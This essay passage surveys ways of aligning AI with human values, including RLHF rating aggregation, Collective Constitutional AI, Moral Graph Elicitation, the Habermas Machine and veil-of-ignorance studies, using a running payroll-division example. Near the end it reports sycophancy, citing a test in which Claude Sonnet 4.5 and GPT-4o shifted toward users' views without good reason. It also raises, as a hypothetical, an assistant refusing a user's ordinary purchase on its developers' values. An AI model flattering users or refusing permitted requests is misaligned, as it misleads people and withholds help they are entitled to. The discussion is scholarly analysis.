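Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, think AI developers already defer too much to what people want. They argue that popular preferences often sustain corruption and prejudice, and that people tend to reward an AI for agreeing with them even when it should correct them. Some of their evidence supports this only weakly. For instance, they cite a survey in which 68 per cent of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but someone can believe this without approving of it.

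They propose a floor with four parts: competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The AI should aim for competence, meaning advice and actions that work, but no gain in competence can justify violating the other three. If the AI can't help without violating one of them, it should refuse. Above the floor, it may adapt to people's different values.

An AI that followed extrapolated volition would deceive people for their own good if idealised humanity endorsed this. Kazeev and Phan forbid such deception whatever idealised humanity would want. They defend the floor as a means to other things, comparing it to Rawls's primary goods, because almost any goal is easier to reach with accurate information, honest advisers and predictable rules. They also argue that each part of the floor can be tested by something other than popularity. Accuracy is tested against the facts, competence against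 results, honesty against the AI's own estimates of what is true, and lawfulness by how predictably officials apply the rules. They concede that choosing such tests is itself part of a particular tradition.

Under this proposal, the payroll AI wouldn't be allowed to falsify the output figures, lie to Y about the draw for the better machine or help the employer evade a minimum wage. It could pay X 50, 60 or 70. It could also pay X 10 and Y 90 if that were legal, although Ana, Ben and Cal would all call this unjust. So the floor rules out fewer ways of dividing the pay than the agreement of extrapolated people does.

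Kazeev and Phan want the floor to exclude AI systems that reproduce misogyny or endorse caste segregation, but it isn't clear that its four requirements do so. An AI could pay a man more because he is a man without stating a falsehood, and in some places without breaking a law. They call a difference of values legitimate if no external benchmark favours one side and both sides respect the floor, but they also say that views about gender roles have no external benchmark. To exclude unequal pay for men and women everywhere, they would need to add a principle of equal treatment, which is the kind of moral claim that the floor was meant to avoid.

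They could look for that principle in lawfulness, which they define as predictable and impersonal rules rather than obedience to every statute. An AI might then refuse to help enforce the land ban. But the 80 could reply that the ban applies predictably to everyone of a certain ancestry. Whether such a rule is impersonal depends on which distinctions between people are arbitrary, and rival conceptions of justice disagree about that.

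Competence also depends on a goal. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines which results count as success, and that a choice between contested goals is one of the legitimate differences above the floor. If the user is the employer, a competent payroll AI might choose whichever division keeps output highest. X and Y would influence the choice only if somebody decided the AI should answer to them too.

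## Collecting real people's judgements to guide AI

A payroll AI can't consult extrapolated people today, but its developers can consult actual ones. They have to decide whose responses to collect (S in the basic formula), what to ask for (R), and under what conditions (C). They also need an aggregation rule to combine the answers.

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, want powerful AI systems to follow "the will of humanity", which they define as everyone's own deliberate preferences about the future, without extrapolation. They concede that turning these preferences into a decision requires an aggregation function, but decline to say which function is right. Anyone who builds a working system has to choose one, even if only by default.

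### Training on human ratings

A language model first learns to predict text. Many developers then train it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

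The reward model contains a rule for combining people's judgements. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, note that many versions of RLHF rest on ideas from social choice theory such as the Bradley–Terry model. This model gives answer *i* a single score *s*ᵢ, and the chance that a rater prefers *i* to *j* depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

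If 60 per cent of raters prefer an answer that recommends 50/50 to one that recommends 70/30, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The formula treats the minority's preference as a chance result, much as a chess rating treats a surprise win by the weaker player. If the developers train the language model hard enough to maximise its score, it will recommend 50/50 every time, and its users will not learn that two raters in five disagreed.

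If raters compare every pair of three answers equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by how many comparisons each one wins, which is the same order the Borda count gives. When the rankings of Ana, Ben and Cal form a cycle, each division wins three of its six comparisons, so all three get the same score, and an irrelevant feature such as a confident tone could decide which one the model recommends. If the developers hire two more raters who share Ana's ranking, 50/50 wins seven of its ten comparisons and comes first.

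The choice of raters therefore matters a great deal. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) point out in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that the comparisons usually come from a small set of paid contractors, who follow instructions from an even smaller set of employees. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that the ratings also leave out people's reasons. Ana and Ben both ranked 50/50 above 60/40, but Ana did so because she thinks equal shares are just, and Ben because he thinks an employer who tries to reward effort is only guessing. Both rankings would train a reward model in the same way.

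Since 2023, researchers have tried several other ways of collecting people's judgements, which answer the four questions differently.

| Method | Respondents | Response | Conditions | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Paid raters | Which of two answers is better | The developer's instructions | One score fitted to all the ratings |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults | Agreement with a proposed rule | Some familiarity with AI | High support in each opinion group |
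| Moral Graph Elicitation | 500 Americans | Whether one value is wiser than another | An interview and a short story | A majority on each pair, then a ranking of the whole network |
| Habermas Machine | Small groups of British residents | A ranking of draft statements | Private opinions and criticisms | A ranked-choice election |
| Veil-of-ignorance experiments | People recruited online | A choice between two principles | Ignorance of one's own position | None, since each participant decides alone |

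### Voting on written rules

Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, replaces many of the human comparisons with a written list of principles. An AI uses the list, called a constitution, to judge which of two answers is better. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), one advantage is that the public can read and debate such a list, which is hardly possible with thousands of separate ratings.

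Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, let members of the public write a constitution for a chatbot. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense and those they thought irrelevant, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which the model had no means of doing.

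To choose among these, software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose one group contains two-thirds of the participants and 95 per cent of its members support a statement, but only 40 per cent of the other group does. About 77 per cent of all participants support the statement, yet it scores only 0.38. A statement could reach the cut-off of 0.723 with about 85 per cent support in both groups, or with unanimous support in one and about 72 per cent in the other.

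*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes this process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right because the smaller group could block what the larger one wanted. People whose view was rare in both groups had no such protection. The cut-off had no moral basis, since the researchers set it so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own constitution.

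The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts, but the public put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test for stereotypes. This is an improvement, but we can call it one only because we already think stereotyping is wrong, and the votes don't show that it is.

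The participants mostly agreed with each other, but partly because the statements were vague. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the process produced supposed values such as "The AI should always do the right thing". Ana, Ben and Cal could all vote for a rule that an AI must divide pay fairly, yet each would expect the AI to recommend a different division. In Rawls's terms, they would agree on the concept of justice but hold different conceptions of it.

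The researchers also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict. A payroll AI with one principle favouring equal treatment and another favouring rewards for hard work would have to weigh them itself. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution, so it is not even clear whether the participants got the behaviour they voted for.

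### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues designed Moral Graph Elicitation to find what lies behind vague statements and slogans. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot: what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do, how to get a 10-year-old to behave when he won't do his homework, or what weapons the 6 January rioters carried. The process then had four steps.

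1. A chatbot asked the participant what an AI should consider in its answer. If she began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked what she had paid attention to in choices of her own.
2. The chatbot turned her replies into a "values card", a list of things to attend to, such as actions that would help the girl to make her own choice. The participant could edit the card until she was satisfied.
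3. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Other participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second.
4. PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, ranked the values. A value does well if arrows lead to it from other values that do well.

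The researchers count one value as wiser than another if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value might, for example, clarify what was important about the other or balance it against a further concern.

The result was a network of 85 values and 100 arrows with only one small cycle, which the researchers ignored when they ranked the values. In the abortion case, a value called "Informed Autonomy" rose towards the top. It was the value most often expressed by women who had had or considered an abortion, although those women had no extra votes. The researchers also showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent said their value was placed fairly.

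That is an impressive level of acceptance, since people don't usually like to hear that others have wiser values. But participants were accepting a process and their own place in its result. They hadn't seen how an AI trained on the network would behave, because the researchers had not yet trained one. GPT-4 had also written each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test for this by showing half the participants a story in which the person moves the other way. If many of them approved of that change too, the arrows would be evidence of how persuasively GPT-4 writes rather than of which values are wiser.

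The choice of questions may also have made agreement easier. All three ask a chatbot for advice or information, and an adviser can leave the decision to the person who asked. People who disagree about abortion law might agree that a chatbot should help a frightened girl to think. Ana and Ben could agree that it should help an employer understand both workers' situations, but the employer would still have to decide how much to pay X. Klingefjord and colleagues expect their method to fail in disputes where one side can win only if the other loses, and suggest separate models or a vote instead. Dividing a fixed 100 units is such a dispute.

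### Drafting a group statement

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named their AI mediator the Habermas Machine after him. They tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

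Each member of a group privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show the members. The members ranked those drafts and criticised the winner in private, and the system wrote revised versions for them to rank again.

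In 75 of the groups, a trained person with a financial incentive also wrote a statement. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. In other groups, about two-thirds of participants preferred the revised statement to the first one. Members' opinions on the questions also moved closer together, which didn't happen when people exchanged views without a mediator.

The voting rule affects which statement wins the simulated election. Suppose the machine predicts, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly each judge would agree with each of two drafts.

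| Draft | Ana | Ben | Cal | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay should reflect what each worker produces | 1 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 1 |
| Effort and equality both matter in setting pay | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

A rule that maximises total agreement selects the first draft, and a rule based only on the least satisfied person selects the second. A later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, reports that the team had tried both kinds of rule in an earlier system, and presents the choice as a way to adapt the machine to different ideas of fairness. When the dispute is itself about fairness, the designer therefore has to take a position on fairness before the mediation starts. The essay adds that the final system gave minority views roughly proportional weight in its first statements and more than proportional weight after the criticisms, which helps dissenters but is also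 a moral choice.

The second draft does well because it does not commit anyone to a figure. All three judges could endorse it and still recommend 50, 70 and 60. High ratings for a group statement are therefore evidence that people agree on its wording. The change in people's own opinions is more significant, because those participants changed their answer to the original question. But support for the majority's position grew after deliberation, so some people may have changed their minds because they learned they were outnumbered, not because they heard a better argument.

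### Choosing a principle from behind a veil

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues turned Rawls's thought experiment into a game with real money. Across five studies, they recruited 2,508 people. Each participant gathered trees in a field alongside three computer programs presented as other people. Some fields had far more trees than others, and participants got their fields at random. An AI assistant could either help the players in the poorest fields or gather as many trees as possible by helping those in the richest. Participants chose which principle it would follow, either before or after learning which field was theirs.

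Participants who didn't yet know their field chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did. In the second study, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high. The effect appeared in four of the five studies. It was not significant in the fifth, where the researchers called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and dropped the verbal descriptions.

After the game, participants learned that they would get a new field and said which principle they would choose now. Some had voted to help the worst-off, benefited from that choice, and now stood to lose from it. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil stuck to the principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position.

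The experiments also bear on Ben's complaint that choosing without knowing one's position turns a question about justice into one about insurance. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness explained about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk explained 6.5 per cent. Participants therefore seem to have considered more than how they themselves might fare.

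Agreement on one of these principles is more substantial than agreement on a vague statement, because the principle specifies whom the AI should help. But participants had only two options, and most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups had preferred a mixture of the two, the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such mixed principles. Neither of their two options rewards effort or output as such, so Ben and Cal would have had to vote for a principle they don't believe in. The researchers also say that experiments like theirs can't settle which principles AI ought to follow.

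### Can public input fill the gap?

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that developers cannot justify an AI's rules to everyone by proving them morally correct, because reasonable people disagree about ethics. We are uncertain about what is right, whether there is a single right answer, and how anyone could find it. Supporters of public input hope to fill this gap with a political justification, that everyone affected had a say.

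Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising form of this argument is about coercion. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its developers disapprove, they are imposing their values on its user. To conclude that the public should set the rules, a supporter has to show four things:

- An AI's rules can coerce people.
- Such coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic process would justify it.
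- Experts who chose the rules could not prevent or justify it.

None of these is easy to show. The user who wants meat isn't coerced if she can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop herself, so a market with many different AI systems might remove the problem without any vote. But such a market protects only the person who chooses the AI. The employer can keep looking until he finds a payroll system that divides the money as he likes, and X and Y have to accept his choice.

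Experts might also justify a choice without claiming to know the truth. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Ana is right and a 30 per cent chance each for Ben and Cal, and that an error of 20 units is twice as bad as an error of 10. Paying X 60 gives an expected error of 7 units, compared with 9 for paying 50 and 11 for paying 70. So the expert should recommend 60, even though Ana's view is the most likely to be right. Steingrüber and Baum mention a rule of this type, called "maximise expected choiceworthiness". But someone has to supply the probabilities, and Ana and Ben would supply different ones.

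The democratic process relies on moral assumptions, for instance that votes should be free and equal, which some of the people affected may reject. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem, and it resembles the regress that arises when respondents vote on the voting rule. They also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator" that is too thin to regulate an AI. If developers then add rules, they are imposing their values again.

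The vague statements in the public's constitution suggest that this second worry is justified. Steingrüber and Baum recommend combining expert judgement with public participation, with safeguards against a few similar AI systems dominating. That seems sensible, though they leave open which questions should go to experts and which to the public. Public input can give people a fair say in rules that will bind them, and so fill part of the gap, but it can't show that X is due 60.

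### When an AI hides the disagreement

Suppose a chatbot agrees with Ana when she says that equal pay for X and Y is obviously fair, and agrees with Ben when he says that pay should follow output. The chatbot represents both views on average across all its users, but neither Ana nor Ben hears the other's. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka call this "sycophantic consensus" in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026). They attribute it to training on human ratings, because raters often reward agreement.

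Vishwarupe and colleagues instead want an AI to admit the limits of any view it expresses, point out when other reasonable views conflict with the user's, and change its position only for a reason, such as a new argument, and never because the user is annoyed. In a small test, two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, tended to shift towards the user's view on contested questions and seldom gave good grounds for doing so. Both models are now old, and the test doesn't show how common the problem is today. The researchers also recognise that someone has to decide which reasons are good, and that people with different values may disagree about this.

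Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Gets the Kidney?* that models can also hide disagreement by being too decisive. They gave several language models 14 pairs of patients who needed the same kidney and compared the answers with those of human participants. People chose the less popular patient 17 per cent of the time. The models did so between 0.2 and 6 per cent of the time, and they rarely expressed indecision even when they could choose to toss a coin. Further training on a small number of human decisions brought the models' answers closer to people's, but didn't fully reproduce human uncertainty.

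It is less clear that an AI should imitate this variety when it makes decisions. A payroll AI that matched the spread of human opinion would pay X 50 in one firm and 70 in another for identical work. Justice requires treating like cases alike, so this would be worse than paying every such worker 60. An AI should report that people's views vary when it describes them, but it shouldn't reproduce that variation at random when it acts on them.

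In *Justice After Identity*, W. Russell Neuman (2026) makes the most direct criticism of treating approval as the standard. He writes that a system trained to win raters' approval is aligned with that procedure, "not necessarily with justice". A population might strongly support a discriminatory policy, but that wouldn't make it just. He thinks preferences are evidence about how an AI should behave, but that someone still has to evaluate them. He also warns that a model may seem wise only because it was trained to acknowledge every perspective and recommend compromise.

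A response-dependent theorist can agree with much of this. Raters who compare answers quickly for pay are not making considered judgements, so their approval isn't what the formula refers to. But none of the other methods comes close to meeting the formula's conditions either. Participants typically finished Moral Graph Elicitation, including the interview and the stories, in 15 minutes, and a round with the Habermas Machine took about as long. If people would still support the discriminatory policy in Neuman's example after careful reflection, like the 80 adults who sincerely favour the land ban, the theorist has no reply to it.

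### What the payroll AI could do

An AI that has to divide the 100 units between X and Y could pick a verdict itself, follow a vote, present the dispute to the employer, or defer to an institution with the authority to decide.

Picking a verdict is quick and treats like cases alike. If the AI picks 60, nobody is more than 10 units from the figure they think just. But neither X nor Y has any reason to accept the AI's authority, and if thousands of firms use the same system, the way it treats effort and luck becomes a pay policy without any legislature having passed it.

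A vote would give people a say, but somebody must first decide who votes. A representative sample of Americans has nothing to gain from the result, while the firm's workers have to live with it. The AI would also need a voting rule, and whether X gets 60 or 70 can depend on which rule it uses. A vote is most useful where the people affected have already accepted a procedure, because the AI then doesn't have to choose one for them.

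Presenting the dispute is the most honest course for an AI that only gives advice. It could tell the employer that careful people favour figures from 50 to 70, explain that they disagree about effort and luck, and add that none of them would pay X 40. This also avoids telling Ana and Ben what each wants to hear. But it leaves the decision to the employer, who may choose the figure that suits him.

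An AI that actually pays people usually does better to defer to a legitimate institution. If X, Y and their colleagues have voted for a pay rule, or their union has negotiated one, the AI can apply it without claiming that the result is just, and X and Y know where to go to change it. The AI still needs some moral judgement to recognise when an institution isn't legitimate. It shouldn't enforce the land ban just because 80 out of 100 people voted for it.

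Ana, Ben and Cal agree that X should get at least 50 and Y at least 30. If no institution has decided yet, the AI could pay those amounts at once, so that Y can cover the rent, and put the remaining 20 in an account that the employer can't touch until X and Y have had a fair chance to argue about it.
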